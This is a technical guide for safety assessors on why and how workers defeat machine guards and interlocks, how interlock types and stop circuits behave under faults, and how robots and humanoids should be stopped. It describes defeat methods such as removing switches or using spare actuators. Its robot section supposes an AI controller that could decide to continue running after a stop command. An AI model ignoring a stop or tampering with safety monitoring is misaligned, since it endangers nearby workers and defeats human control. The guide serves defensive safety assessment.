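In the HVBG forms, defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. If the defeat saves the full 90 seconds per jam, the operator recovers that time by the eighth jam, about halfway through the first shift. The operator gains 10.5 minutes on the first shift and 22.5 minutes on each later one. Over 220 shifts a year, this comes to more than 80 hours, which a production manager would notice even without knowing the cause.

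The same arithmetic may help explain why workers so often leave a defeat in place. Elsewhere, the report gives an average of 12 minutes for undoing a defeat. An operator who defeated the interlock every morning and restored it every evening would spend 24 minutes to save 22.5, so the defeat saves time only if it is left in place.

In general, if the safeguard adds *t* minutes to each intervention and there are *n* interventions per shift, a worker who spends *c* minutes defeating it recovers that time after *c*/(*nt*) shifts. Some of the defeats in the HVBG study took up to three hours, which a worker in the milling cell would recover after eight shifts. Because the saving recurs every day, making a defeat more laborious does little to deter workers unless the extra work also makes the defeat easier to discover. If the site instead fixed the conveyor so that castings jammed only once a shift,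 workers would need eight shifts to recover the time spent on the 12-minute defeat.

An assessor needs real values for *n* and *t*, which the site may not have. Operators cleared faults themselves in 94% of the HVBG cases, although only 36% of operators were trained to do so, and 30% sometimes did not report a fault. Successfully defeating a safeguard makes the data even scarcer, because nobody has a reason to complain to the manufacturer about jams that take little time to clear. The HVBG report recommends recording how often faults occur to check the machine against its specification, and states explicitly that the purpose is not to incriminate the worker. For one door, an assessor can measure *n* and *t* with a tally sheet and a stopwatch.

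### Why the danger seems small

Operators rated the danger of the same defeats much lower than inspectors and company safety professionals did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), the operators' average was 2.53, while the average for inspectors and safety professionals was 4.23. More than half of the inspectors and safety professionals considered the danger high or very high, compared with 9% of operators. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006), Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, who were members of the study team, say the operators significantly underestimated the danger.

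The HVBG report attributes the difference to experience. Each time a worker reaches past a defeated guard and nothing happens, the action seems a little safer, until the worker no longer weighs the risk. Only 7% of operators felt unsure at a machine with a defeated safeguard, although almost 90% knew about the defeat. Thrill-seeking was rare, with 3% regarding defeating a safeguard as a sporting challenge.

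A made-up example shows how misleading such experience can be. Suppose reaching past a defeated guard injures a worker once in 20,000 times. A worker who clears 15 jams a shift for 220 shifts a year reaches in 3,300 times, and has an 85% chance of getting through the first year unharmed. Over ten years, the chance of at least one injury is 81%. The report suggests using projections like this in training, since a worker's first year will usually seem to confirm that the defeat is harmless.

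However, the gap between 2.53 and 4.23 does not show that low perceived danger causes defeat. The operators in this sample worked at machines with defeated safeguards, and people who thought defeat very dangerous were less likely to be included. Some operators may also have played down the danger because they were talking to an inspector. Inspectors are also biased, because they investigate accidents and seldom see the thousands of shifts on which nothing goes wrong. Accidents had occurred on 27 of the 202 machines and near accidents on another 13, although according to the report, defeat was not the only cause. The danger was therefore not negligible, but these figures do not establish which rating was more accurate.

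### Managers who knew

In the IFA survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a defeat in a company they worked for or looked after. Only 16.9% could clearly rule this out. On the HVBG forms, which came only from firms where someone had defeated a safeguard, almost 60% of respondents said that their firm tolerated defeat, and about 14% said that operators were expected to defeat safeguards. One passage of the HVBG report gives 61% instead of 14%, but this contradicts the rest of the report and is probably a mistake.

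DGUV uses the IFA survey to compare companies where superiors tolerated defeat with companies where they did not. Workers had defeated safeguards permanently or temporarily on 33% of machines in the tolerant companies and 22.9% in the others. In the tolerant companies, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by defeat, compared with 17.9% in the others. DGUV calls these percentages accident rates, but respondents said only whether an accident had ever happened, not how often.

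EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* describes the link between tolerance and accidents as statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not show that tolerance doubles the number of accidents. The survey asked whether a superior had been aware of a defeat, so a manager who discovered one and stopped it the same day would count as aware. Accidents can also make managers aware, because they usually find out about a defeated guard once it has injured somebody. And an adviser who looks after fifty firms has had more opportunities than a safety officer in a single plant to see both an accident and a manager who knew about a defeat.

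Company size alone probably explains little of the difference in defeat between machines where a manager knew and other machines. Respondents from firms with fewer than 50 employees did report more defeat than those from large firms, and 59.1% of them said that a manager had known, compared with 45% in large firms. But if the defeat rate depended only on size, the survey's averages would imply that safeguards were defeated on about 28% of machines where a manager knew and 27% elsewhere. The actual gap is about ten points.

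Unsuitable machines may matter more than lax management. If a press cannot run at the required speed with its guard closed, workers will defeat the guard to keep up, and their manager will ignore it for the same reason. Reprimanding the manager would then change little until someone replaced or modified the press. A site can test management's influence directly by enforcing its rules on some machines first, without changing the equipment, and comparing the results of unannounced checks before and after.

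Manufacturers' staff sometimes show workers how to defeat a safeguard. In 19 of the 202 HVBG cases, the manufacturer's maintenance or installation service had pointed out ways to do it, and in ten cases the machine came with the means, such as a key or a code. In the IFA survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen manufacturers' employees defeat safeguards, most often during installation, test runs and commissioning. The first figure counts machines and the second counts people who had ever seen it happen, so the difference between them is not evidence of an increase. An operator who learned to defeat a safeguard from the manufacturer's fitter has some reason to believe that it is acceptable, so an assessor should ask who first did it and when.

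### Scoring the incentive

IFA developed a method for identifying motives to defeat a safeguard before anyone acts on them, and ISO 14119 includes it as guidance for designers. The method is a matrix with tasks in the rows and possible benefits of defeat in the columns. In *MaSeM*, DGUV's web application based on the matrix, the user enters the machine's operating modes and safeguards, then every task that people carry out in the protected area. For each task, the user enters the benefits of defeat, such as higher output or a better view, and how much they would matter. The application uses these entries to determine the incentive to defeat each safeguard. DGUV recommends that only people familiar with operating the machine carry out the assessment.

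For the door of the milling cell, a simplified version might contain these entries:

| Task behind the door | Possible with the interlock working? | Benefit of defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Free a jammed casting | Yes, after stopping the arm | 90 seconds per jam |
| Teach the arm a new position | Yes, in manual mode | Small, if manual mode works well |
| See why castings slip at full speed | No | The only close view of the fault |

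The last row is the most serious, even if the task comes up only once a month. Nobody can do the task with the interlock working, so instructions and penalties will not solve the problem. The remedy for the first row is fewer jams or a faster restart.

A designer can fill in such a matrix before the machine exists, but can only guess how much time pressure operators will face and whether their managers will tolerate defeat. Researchers in Quebec therefore adapted the method for machines already in use. *A holistic assessment tool to estimate the probability of bypassing safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2019) sets out four steps: list the activities and operating modes, find out whether anyone has bypassed the safeguard, rate the incentives, and derive a probability level. Its 72 incentives come from earlier literature and are grouped under ergonomics, productivity, behaviour,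 the machine or its safeguards, and corporate climate. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020) presents the tool as a way to analyse incentives "rather than blaming operators".

For each activity, the assessor rates every incentive as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant one. A spreadsheet then assigns the level:

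| Probability level | Has someone bypassed the safeguard? | Incentives found |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half have a significant effect |
| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half have a significant effect |
| Moderate | No | At least one |
| Low | No | None |

In the Quebec trial, workers had bypassed safeguards in 20 of the 37 activities. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports that the safety practitioners cited convenience as an actual incentive 18 times, and the lack of any other way to do the task was cited 17 times. Habit, poor visibility and lack of management commitment each came up 11 times. When the practitioners were asked yes-or-no questions about the tool, 18 of their 22 usable answers (82%) were positive, but only four companies took part.

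The tool assigns its top two probability levels only if someone has already bypassed the safeguard. In one plant, the practitioner found 40 incentives to bypass the light curtain on a press during preventive maintenance, but the tool rated the probability as moderate because nobody had done it yet. In another, a fixed guard with two incentives received the higher rating of significant because someone had already bypassed it. The rule for high can also give odd results. An activity with three incentives, two of them significant, is rated high, but if the assessor finds three more slight incentives, the rating drops to significant. An assessor who wants to prevent the next defeat should therefore consider the strong incentives as well as the level.

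The trial included one robot cell, at a company that builds such equipment for its customers. Workers there had bypassed a safety function while teaching the robot its movements, and the tool rated the probability of a bypass as high. The incentives included time pressure and habit, and the practitioners also noted that the bypass was easy and hard to detect. Opening the enclosure or pressing the emergency stop button triggered this function. Where a door and a button share a function, a worker who only wants to defeat the door safeguard may disable the button as well, so an assessor who finds that safeguard defeated should also test the emergency stop.

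## Judging how easily a guard or interlock can be defeated

Workers in the HVBG study seldom had much trouble defeating a safeguard. According to the report on DGUV's website, about three quarters of the recorded defeats required no specially bought or made tool or key. The report also gives an average time of 12 minutes to defeat a safeguard, but this figure is less certain because the report gives the same average for restoring one, and one of the two may be a mistake.

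The typical defeat probably took less than the 12-minute average, because some took up to three hours and pulled the average up. If five defeats in a hundred took three hours each, those five would account for 9 of the 12 minutes, and the other 95 would have averaged just over 3 minutes. However, the forms cover only successful defeats, so they don't count workers who tried and gave up, or who looked at a well-protected door and never tried.

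### Which safeguards workers defeat

On the 202 forms, inspectors ticked movable guards 148 times and fixed guards 101 times, out of 279 ticks. Light curtains, two-hand controls and enabling devices hardly appeared. The forms also mention how workers defeated the safeguard 126 times. In 92 of these mentions (73%), workers tampered with an electromechanical position switch, which signals to the controls whether a guard is closed. In 11 (8.7%) they dismantled a fixed guard, and in 4 (3.2%) they changed software.

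Inspectors ticked the box for fixed guards 101 times but recorded only 11 cases of dismantling. At least 76 of the 202 forms don't record how the safeguard was defeated, and some of these may involve fixed guards. Some inspectors may also have ticked the fixed-guard box because a defeated door had a fence around it. The 101 ticks are therefore not good evidence that workers had taken down 101 fences or covers.

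HVBG did not publish separate times for each kind of safeguard, so any ranking by effort has to rely on the report's descriptions of the work. The last column of the table comes from the later IFA survey, in which DGUV asked respondents how often workers defeat each kind.

| Safeguard | Effort needed to defeat it | Mentions on the HVBG forms (of 126) | IFA respondents who said "frequently" or "permanently" |
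|---|---|---|---|
| Movable guard with a position switch | Low: the switch is usually easy to reach | 92 | 45.4% |
| Fixed guard | Higher: several screws, often hard to reach | 11 | 32.1% |
| Safety software | High: detailed knowledge of the controls | 4 | Not asked |
| Protective device | Not recorded | Not listed | 14.9% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of respondents, so they do not mean that workers defeat 45% of doors. Most of these respondents chose "frequently", and only 6.3% said that workers defeat movable guards permanently. Neither survey counted the firms' safeguards of each kind. A plant with ten interlocked doors for every light curtain would have ten times as many defeated doors as defeated light curtains, even if workers defeated both at the same rate.

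The low figure for software is out of date. When HVBG collected the forms in 2004, programmable safety controllers were new to the market, so most machines had no safety software to change. Inspectors were also less likely to notice a software change than a missing switch. The share could be much higher on a robot whose speed and force limits are set in software.

### Why workers mostly leave light curtains alone

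People may leave a protective device alone because it is hard to defeat or because it hinders work less than other devices do. DGUV favours the second explanation, although survey respondents were not asked to compare the effort of defeating different devices.

Fixed guards provide some support for this view. They take more work to defeat than a door switch, yet about twice as many respondents reported frequent or permanent defeat of fixed guards as of protective devices. The extra effort evidently does not deter workers when a guard is in their way every day. But nobody had bypassed the press light curtain in the Quebec trial, despite the 40 incentives to do so. Workers may have left it alone because it was difficult to defeat, though this is a single case.

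The reason workers rarely defeat light curtains hardly matters when estimating how often they will do so for convenience, because the low rate already reflects it. It matters a great deal for sabotage. If workers leave light curtains alone because they have no reason to defeat them, the 14.9% figure is no evidence that a curtain would withstand someone who did have a reason. An assessor should also be wary of a curtain that has become a nuisance. If the muting on the milling cell fails and the curtain stops the arm every time a casting passes through, workers have as much reason to defeat the curtain as they would a slow door.

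### The five types of interlock

ISO 14119 classifies interlocks by how the switch detects the guard and whether the actuator is coded. The actuator is the separate part, usually on the door, that operates the switch. A coded actuator has a special shape, magnet arrangement or electronic tag that matches a certain switch. The 2024 edition added trapped-key devices as a fifth type, as the interlock maker Fortress Safety explains in *Main changes in the ISO 14119 standard for interlocking devices* (2025).

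| Type | How it detects the guard | Coded actuator? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By contact | No | Switch inside a hinge |
| 2 | By contact | Yes | Switch that a shaped metal tongue operates |
| 3 | Without contact | No | Proximity switch |
| 4 | Without contact | Yes | Reader for a radio (RFID) tag |
| 5 | Through a key that moves between locks | Does not apply; the keys are coded | Door lock that opens only with a key from the disconnector |

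A higher type number does not mean better protection. Workers in the HVBG study defeated type 2 switches more often than any other type, in at least 48 of the 92 mentions, even though these switches have coded actuators. They may also have been the most common type. The HVBG report suggests replacing them with hinge switches, which are uncoded type 1 switches but are generally not easy to defeat.

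ISO sorts coded actuators into three levels by the number of different codes available: low (1 to 9), medium (10 to 1,000) and high (more than 1,000). A switch with only one possible code therefore still counts as coded, although every actuator of that model fits every switch. DGUV's *Auswahl und Anbringung von Verriegelungseinrichtungen* (2014), a guide to choosing and fitting interlocks, explains that the uniform code on standard actuators only distinguishes them from simple objects such as screwdrivers. An individually coded actuator is practically unique and works with a single switch.

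The number of codes matters because factories are full of actuators. Suppose a site has 20 doors with the same model of switch, and the manufacturer assigns *n* codes at random. The chance that at least one of the other 19 actuators fits a given door is

1 − (1 − 1/*n*)¹⁹

With one code this is 100%, with nine codes 89%, with ten 86% and with a thousand 2%. Medium-level coding can therefore be almost as weak as low-level coding or almost as strong as high-level coding, so an assessor should ask the manufacturer for the number of codes.

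Spare actuators are another means of defeating interlocks. Switch manufacturers told the HVBG team in confidence that they sold markedly more actuators than switches. Some of the extra actuators must have replaced worn or bent parts, but the team clearly suspected that others were used to defeat interlocks. DGUV's *Risikobeurteilung von Maschinen und Anlagen* (2019), a guide for manufacturers, says that they must never supply spare actuators with a machine. Some respondents to the IFA survey nevertheless reported that manufacturers had supplied them.

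A Type 5 interlock forces people to act in a fixed order. If the milling cell had one, a worker would have to switch off the disconnector to release a key, then use that key to open the door. The door lock would hold the key until someone closed and locked the door again, so nobody could restore power while the door was open. This works only if there is no second key, and the 2024 edition has separate clauses on retaining and copying keys. Fortress Safety records its key codes and their locations in a database, but the stated purpose is to prevent accidental duplicates, so an assessor still has to find out who on site holds spares.

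### What each measure adds

ISO discusses the motivation to defeat an interlock before covering measures that make defeat harder. The HVBG report gives a practical reason for this order. If workers have to defeat a machine's safeguards to run it, additional obstacles only change how they do it.

DGUV's guide for manufacturers argues that making defeat harder is still worthwhile, because workers may defeat a safeguard even for a small benefit if it takes little time or material. The two positions are compatible. If a monthly task goes five minutes faster without the door, a defeat that takes 12 minutes to carry out recovers that time in the third month, but one that takes three hours needs three years. In the milling cell, even the three-hour defeat recovers its time after eight shifts. Making defeat harder therefore works well only against weak incentives.

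The interlock guide describes several ways to make interlocks harder to defeat, and they address different problems. Coding prevents people from operating the switch with an everyday object or, if there are enough codes, with the actuator from another door, but it does not keep the door's own actuator in place.

DGUV lists welding, gluing, rivets and one-way screws as methods of permanent fixing. Fixing alone is not enough, because the switch may still respond to some other object, though DGUV makes an exception for hinge switches. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, written while the new edition was in preparation, reports that the draft no longer accepted security screws as permanent. Whatever the final wording, an assessor should check whether anyone can undo the screw, because an unusual head only helps while the matching tool is rare.

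Concealed mounting puts the switch and actuator behind a cover or out of reach. DGUV always requires one or the other for type 3 devices, which are uncoded proximity switches, because any suitable piece of material can trigger them, including stray metal chips. Concealment makes machines harder to build and maintain, and according to the HVBG report, designers have difficulty getting such solutions accepted.

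Monitoring can reveal a defeat soon after it happens, although it does not make defeat harder. The controls can check whether the door opens when the work requires it, prompt the operator to open it at regular intervals, or compare the signals of two switches. The HVBG report proposes that the controls stop the machine if an expected signal is missing, and it adds that operators must not have access to this part of the program. If the cell has an AI controller, that controller should not have access either.

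When DGUV asked respondents to the IFA survey what helps most to prevent defeat, 72.4% chose "intelligent safeguards", a group that includes controls able to detect defeat, and 53.5% chose safeguards that are harder to defeat. These are opinions, and the survey did not measure whether machines with such controls had fewer defeats.

### Whom the measures are meant to stop

Under ISO's definition of defeat, these measures have to stop a worker using bare hands, coins or adhesive tape from a pocket, and screwdrivers, wrenches or pliers from an ordinary toolbox. A worker with these items and a few minutes should not be able to defeat a well-designed interlock.

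Standards writers have gradually expanded this list. The older European standard, EN 1088, described people operating the switch by hand or with an easily available object. According to the HVBG report, a draft amendment of May 2005 added spare actuators and the removal of switches or actuators with common tools. The older wording did not cover 69 of the 126 mentions in the previous year's forms. Workers had removed the switch or its actuator in 61 of these and used a spare in the other 8.

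According to DGUV, reasonably foreseeable defeat does not include taking an interlock apart with heavy tools, such as a crowbar or an angle grinder, or bridging its electrical contacts. Yet most factories employ or hire electricians who could bridge a contact, and many have an angle grinder in the workshop. Someone who works at the factory could therefore defeat an interlock that fully meets the standard.

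The measures also assume human strength and reach. DGUV warns that a person who pulls hard enough can sometimes force open an electromagnetic door lock without damaging it. In one of its example circuits, the designer may rely on the lock only if the forces on it, for instance from a user, stay below its rated holding force. A robot stronger than a person could exceed that force, and a tall robot may be able to reach a switch mounted too high for a person. An assessor can already compare the strength and reach on a robot's data sheet with the lock's holding force and the switch's height. Whether the robot has the skill to use a worker's tools is a separate question.

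### Two interlocks for the same door

Suppose the door of the milling cell has a type 2 switch with a metal tongue and low-level coding. Ordinary screws hold the switch and tongue in place, and anyone standing at the door can see and reach them. The site is considering a type 4 switch with an individually coded tag instead. The HVBG forms show which defeat methods the new switch would make harder.

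| What workers did to position switches | Mentions (of 92) | Low-coded switch, ordinary screws | High-coded switch, ordinary screws | High-coded switch, permanently fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the switch or its actuator | 61 | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Used another object as the actuator | 23 | Fairly easy | Hard | Hard |
| Used a spare actuator | 8 | Easy | Hard | Hard |

High-level coding alone addresses only 31 of the 92 mentions. In the other 61, workers removed the switch or the door's actuator, and an unscrewed actuator still has the right code. If the site can afford only one improvement to this door, permanently fixing the existing switch and tongue would address more of the recorded methods than installing a new switch with ordinary screws. Doing both would address all three methods.

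The starting estimate for permanent defeat of a single door is 5%. Based on these proportions, high-level coding would lower it to 3.3% if everyone who would have used another object or a spare gave up, but it would stay at 5% if they all removed the actuator instead. With permanent fixing as well, the rate could be anywhere between almost zero and 5%, depending on how many people found another method. This assumes that workers today choose methods in the same proportions as in 2004 and that the starting estimate comes from doors with simple switches. Neither German survey compared defeat rates at different levels of coding, so only a count at the site can narrow the range.

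For this door, the upper end is more realistic until the site deals with the time lost to jams and with people being unable to see castings slip, because a better switch would not fix either problem.

Monitoring would help more here than on most doors, because the controls can detect when a casting has jammed. If the jam clears and the controls have not registered the door opening, the interlock has probably been bypassed. With 15 jams in an eight-hour shift, the controls would usually detect a bypass within about half an hour. Having the operator open the door once per shift as a test would also reveal a permanent defeat, but could easily miss one that lasted ten minutes. Neither check protects the person who clears the first jam after the bypass, since the controls can only register the missing signal afterwards.

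The assessor should then check the rest of the fence for panels without their own switch. If ordinary bolts hold the panel beside the door, a person who cannot defeat the new interlock can get in by removing the panel instead.

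## Working out what happens when a sensor is blocked or a wire is cut

If a forklift crushes the cable between the door switch and the safety controller of the milling cell, the arm will most likely stop, because a broken wire has the same effect as opening the door. Crude damage to a well-designed stop circuit usually stops the machine, so someone who wants to run it without protection gains little by cutting a wire.

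Under the de-energisation principle, a machine needs energy to run and reaches its safe state when that energy is lost. The draft third edition of ISO 13849-2, which covers the design and validation of safety controls, applies the principle to relays as well as to buttons and switches. A relay's contacts are normally open, and it needs current in its coil to hold them closed. The principle does not apply where losing energy is itself dangerous, for instance because a clamp would release its workpiece.

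### One fault at a time

The second column of the table applies if the milling cell has fail-safe wiring and two channels, both monitored by the safety controller. The last column applies if the cell has a single unmonitored channel.

| Fault | Two monitored channels | What detects the fault | One unmonitored channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut wire | Arm stops | Missing current, then disagreement between the channels | Arm stops if the contacts are normally closed |
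| Lost supply | Arm stops | The contactors drop out without power | Arm stops |
| Blocked light beam | Arm stops | The light curtain | Arm stops if the curtain is working |
| Covered scanner | Arm should stop | The scanner | Depends on the scanner |
| Short circuit | Arm stops, at once or when someone next opens the door | Test pulses, or disagreement between the channels | Arm may keep running with the door open |
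| Contactor stuck closed | Arm stops but cannot restart | A monitoring contact | Arm keeps running |

In the simplest case, a wire is cut, one channel goes dead and the controller stops the arm. The controller also compares the two channels, which is called discrepancy monitoring. The channels should open and close almost together. If they disagree for longer than a set time, the controller reports a fault and blocks a restart until someone has dealt with it. ISO never allows designers to assume that a wire will stay intact, so every design should handle this fault.

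If the whole cell loses power, the contactors open and the arm's brakes hold it in place, but the gripper may drop the casting. IFA's handbook on machine controls (2017) lists loads held up by electric or hydraulic drives as a typical problem. It adds that the reliability calculation leaves out mains failures and people switching off the disconnector. An assessor therefore has to check what the machine does without power, since the performance level may not cover this.

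A light curtain reacts the same way to a board leaning in its beams as to a person. Pilz's *OSSD definition* explains that a curtain typically has two output signals, which switch off when something interrupts the beams. The board therefore stops the arm, unless the controls are muting the curtain at that moment.

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam. A cover over its window should therefore register as an object very close by, and the scanner should switch off its outputs. How reliably this happens depends on the model and on how the site has set the protected area. An assessor can check both factors by consulting the manual and running a supervised test.

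Short circuits are more dangerous than cut wires because current can bypass the switch and return to the controller. The shorted channel then signals that the door is closed even when it is open. If there is a second channel, it still signals that the door is open and the arm stops, but in a single-channel circuit the arm may keep moving.

Contacts can also stick. ISO lets designers assume that the contacts of a switch with direct opening action will separate, but not the contacts of a contactor, which can weld together. Designers therefore often put two contactors in series, so that either one can cut the power. Each has an extra contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, that the controller monitors to check whether they have opened. If one contactor has welded, the other stops the arm and the controller prevents a restart.

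### How a circuit tests itself

Without further tests, a short circuit could stay hidden until somebody opened the door. Woller (2024), in *Machine Safety Basics*, explains how test pulses reveal many such faults earlier. The safety controller sends its signal voltage through the button or door switch and interrupts it very briefly in a repeating pattern. If the pattern comes back changed, because of a broken wire, crossed wires or a short to the supply, the controller goes into its safe state. Test pulses miss some short circuits, which show up only when a person uses the safeguard and the two channels disagree.

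Light curtains and laser scanners generate their own test pulses. KEYENCE's *SL-V Series User Manual* describes a light curtain that periodically switches its outputs off for a moment while nobody is in the beams. If the expected off signal does not come back, the curtain registers a fault in its output or wiring and locks itself out. The contactors must not react to these short interruptions, or the arm would stop at every test.

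According to Woller, the safety controller generally filters out pulses from such a sensor, and the engineer should switch off the controller's own pulses on those inputs. If somebody later replaces the sensor with a plain switch and forgets to switch the controller's pulses back on, neither device tests the wiring. The change does not affect normal operation, so an assessor would have to compare the controller's settings with the connected devices to find the problem.

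ISO 13849-1 sorts circuits into categories according to what one fault does to them.

| Category | Usual structure | After a single fault |
|---|---|---|
| B and 1 | One channel, no tests | The protection may be lost |
| 2 | One channel with regular tests | The protection may be lost until the next test |
| 3 | Two channels | The protection still works, but some faults stay hidden and can add up |
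| 4 | Two channels | The protection still works, and the controls find faults before they add up to a failure |

IFA lists the highest performance level as b for category B, c for category 1 and d for category 2. A stop function correctly rated d or e should therefore have regular tests or a second channel.

Tests help only if they find the fault before somebody relies on the safeguard. For category 2, IFA's general rule is at least 100 tests for each time the safeguard has to act, unless the test runs at that moment and is fast enough to prevent harm. Operators open the door of the milling cell 15 times a shift, so the controls would have to test its circuit 1,500 times per shift, or about every 19 seconds. An emergency stop that people need once a year would require a test only every three or four days.

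It is reasonable to assume that a random failure will be found before anyone needs the stop button, because a part is unlikely to break in the few days before an emergency. This is a poor assumption for sabotage, since the person who disables the stop may also cause the emergency. An assessor worried about sabotage should therefore check how long damage could go undetected, and not rely on the performance level alone.

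If people rarely press an emergency stop that has two channels, a fault that test pulses miss can remain in one channel for months, and a second fault then disables the button. Pressing each button at regular intervals gives the controller a chance to detect that the channels' signals differ.

### Faults that disappear without a repair

Suppose the milling cell gets a second door, and the designer saves money by wiring the switches of both doors in series to one pair of inputs. When a contact on the first door sticks, the controller detects that the channels disagree, stops the arm and blocks a restart. Somebody looking for the cause then opens and closes the second door. Both channels open and close correctly, so the controller clears the fault. The arm can run again, although only one contact on the first door still works.

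The technical report ISO/TR 24119 calls this fault masking, meaning that the operation of healthy parts resets a fault or prevents its detection. The report describes the same accidental reset with a damaged cable. It also describes a sequence in which the controller never detects the fault, because the second door is already open when somebody opens the first. In each case, a further fault at the first door can leave the arm running while that door is open.

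ISO limits series-connected switches of this kind to performance level d, and to less if masking is likely. In its simplified method, the limit depends on how many doors people open more than once an hour and whether more than one operator can open them. People open the milling cell's first door almost twice an hour, so it counts as frequently used. With a single operator and a rarely used second door, the designer may claim a medium level of fault detection. If a second operator can open the second door, the designer may claim no fault detection, and the limit drops to c. Better cabling and test pulses can raise the limit under ISO's more detailed method.

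One of ISO's examples is a robot cell with two doors, each opened about ten times a year. Although several operators work there, the circuit qualifies for medium fault detection because the doors are so rarely open. If people routinely had both doors open together, the designer could not claim any fault detection. The same applies if other kinds of contact are wired in series with the door switches, which would include an emergency stop button.

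The simplest remedy is to give each door its own pair of inputs. ISO also accepts extra contacts wired separately to a monitoring device, or switches that test themselves. It has since moved this material into an annex of ISO 14119, the interlock standard. On an existing machine, an assessor can compare the number of doors with the number of safety input pairs on the wiring diagram. If there are more doors than pairs, the maintenance log is worth checking too, because a fault may still be there if its lockout cleared without a repair.

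### Faults that designers may leave out

Because no designer can provide for every imaginable fault, the standards allow fault exclusion, which means assuming that a certain fault will not happen. IFA says a designer can justify an exclusion by the technical improbability of the fault, generally accepted experience or the requirements of the application. The designer then leaves the fault out of the reliability calculation, and the circuit needs no monitoring for it.

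ISO's draft never allows a designer to rule out a broken wire, but it does allow a designer to rule out a short circuit between two wires if they are protected. Fixed cables in ducting or armour qualify, as do wires inside an electrical enclosure that meets the standard. A forklift can hit an exposed cable on the floor but is unlikely to press two particular wires together inside a steel cabinet.

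That reasoning is sound for accidents, but a person with a key to the cabinet can cause damage that the designer had good reason to ignore, and the circuit may not detect it. The rule that crude damage stops the machine is therefore weaker inside cabinets and ducts than outside them. ISO requires designers to justify and document each exclusion, so an assessor can ask for the list. For each item, the assessor should find out who can open the enclosure and whether a robot could reach it. An exclusion that relies on a locked door also depends on how well the site controls the key.

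### Circuits that keep running

Old or simple machines may have a single channel with no monitoring. This can be adequate for a low risk, and a cut wire will still stop the machine if the circuit's contacts are normally closed, but the circuit gives no protection if its contactor sticks. Even a tested circuit does not always stop the machine. Up to performance level c, IFA accepts a warning instead where the controls cannot bring about a safe state, for instance because the contacts of the only contactor have welded.

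Some machines are designed to keep running after a fault. A white paper from the safety-equipment maker Pilz sets out conditions under which a machine may continue to operate after its controls detect a fault in a safety function. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, limits this approach to circuits that began with two channels, because the remaining channel can still stop the machine. A machine that runs while showing a fault message is therefore not necessarily badly designed, but it has lost its backup, and the site should know how long the designer allows it to continue.

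Ordinary cameras are a more serious exception. A safety-rated light curtain has to keep signalling that the opening is clear, and the arm stops if the signal does. Software that looks for people in a camera image often slows the robot only when it recognises someone. If dirt covers the lens, the software may find nobody and let the robot continue without slowing. Developers can add checks for a dark or frozen image, but an assessor should not count the system as a safeguard unless somebody has designed and assessed the whole chain as a safety function.

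Some companies are trying to bring such perception up to the required standard. NVIDIA is working with Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, on a system that detects people near Agility's robot Digit. The companies intend it to meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, with third-party certification as the last step. Hardware also limits what such systems can achieve. In its draft of ISO 13849-2, ISO considers it highly unlikely that a single chip can provide two independent channels unless it has a special internal architecture. IFA likewise warns that running redundant software on one set of hardware does not generally protect against a hardware failure.

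The most important exception for a site with capable robots is a stop command that passes through the AI controller's software. If the red button only sends the AI controller a halt message, the robot stops only if that software is running, receives the message and acts on it. A software crash would prevent the stop, and so would a decision by the AI controller to continue. Using two buttons and two cables would not help, because both channels would end in the same program.

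The AI controller and the safety controller can still exchange information. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Amit Goel of NVIDIA says that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often. The stop can still be reliable if the safety controller can cut motor power without relying on the AI controller. The link between them also needs protection. ISO does not let designers rule out what it calls masquerade, in which a message from an ordinary component passes for one from a safety component. An assessor can test the separation in a cleared area by shutting down the AI controller while the motors still have power, then checking that the stop button cuts that power.

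### Robots that carry their own power

Opening the disconnector on the wall cuts power to, at most, the charging station of a mobile robot next to the milling cell. The robot can keep working until its battery runs down. In 2025, Agility Robotics announced a battery for Digit that lasts up to four hours. The next model, Digit 5, runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine minutes, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Even 90 minutes is far too long to wait in an emergency, so the site depends on the robot's own stop circuit.

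A robot's stop circuit usually starts with a button on the robot, and often a wireless one as well. A wireless button has no steady current whose loss could signal a stop, so designers can have the transmitter send messages continuously while nobody presses the button. If no message arrives within a set time, the robot stops. A flat transmitter battery or radio interference therefore stops the robot, as a cut wire would.

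A simpler wireless button sends a message only when somebody presses it. If the transmitter is broken or out of range, the robot receives nothing and keeps going. The two kinds can look identical, but an assessor can tell them apart by switching off the transmitter while the robot is moving in a cleared area.

How long a robot waits for a missing message before braking also matters. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot that waits half a second travels 75 centimetres before it begins to brake. A shorter wait reduces this distance but makes the robot stop more often for harmless interference, which gives workers a reason to bypass the wireless stop.

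Losing the signal can itself create a danger, as it did with Agility Robotics' robot Digit. In *Built for the Real World*, the company says that its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell over when communication failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt if it loses communication.

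### Robots that fall without power

A robot on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power at once, as in a category 0 stop, makes it fall. Some humanoids weigh close to 200 pounds (91 kilograms), and Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint that one "can fall over and crush you". Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms. Because it is 1.81 metres tall, a person should stay at least two metres away from one that might topple, and further if it is walking or has its arms raised.

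Digit's category 1 stop leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop gently and safely, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the on-board safety controller provides functions at performance level d.

During this interval the robot can still move, and it relies on balancing software that may be faulty. If the safety controller cuts the power after a fixed time, a software fault won't prevent the cutoff, although the robot may fall. If the controller waits for a signal that the robot is stable, a fault in that signal could keep the motors powered for longer. An assessor should ask the manufacturer which method a robot uses and what the longest possible delay is.

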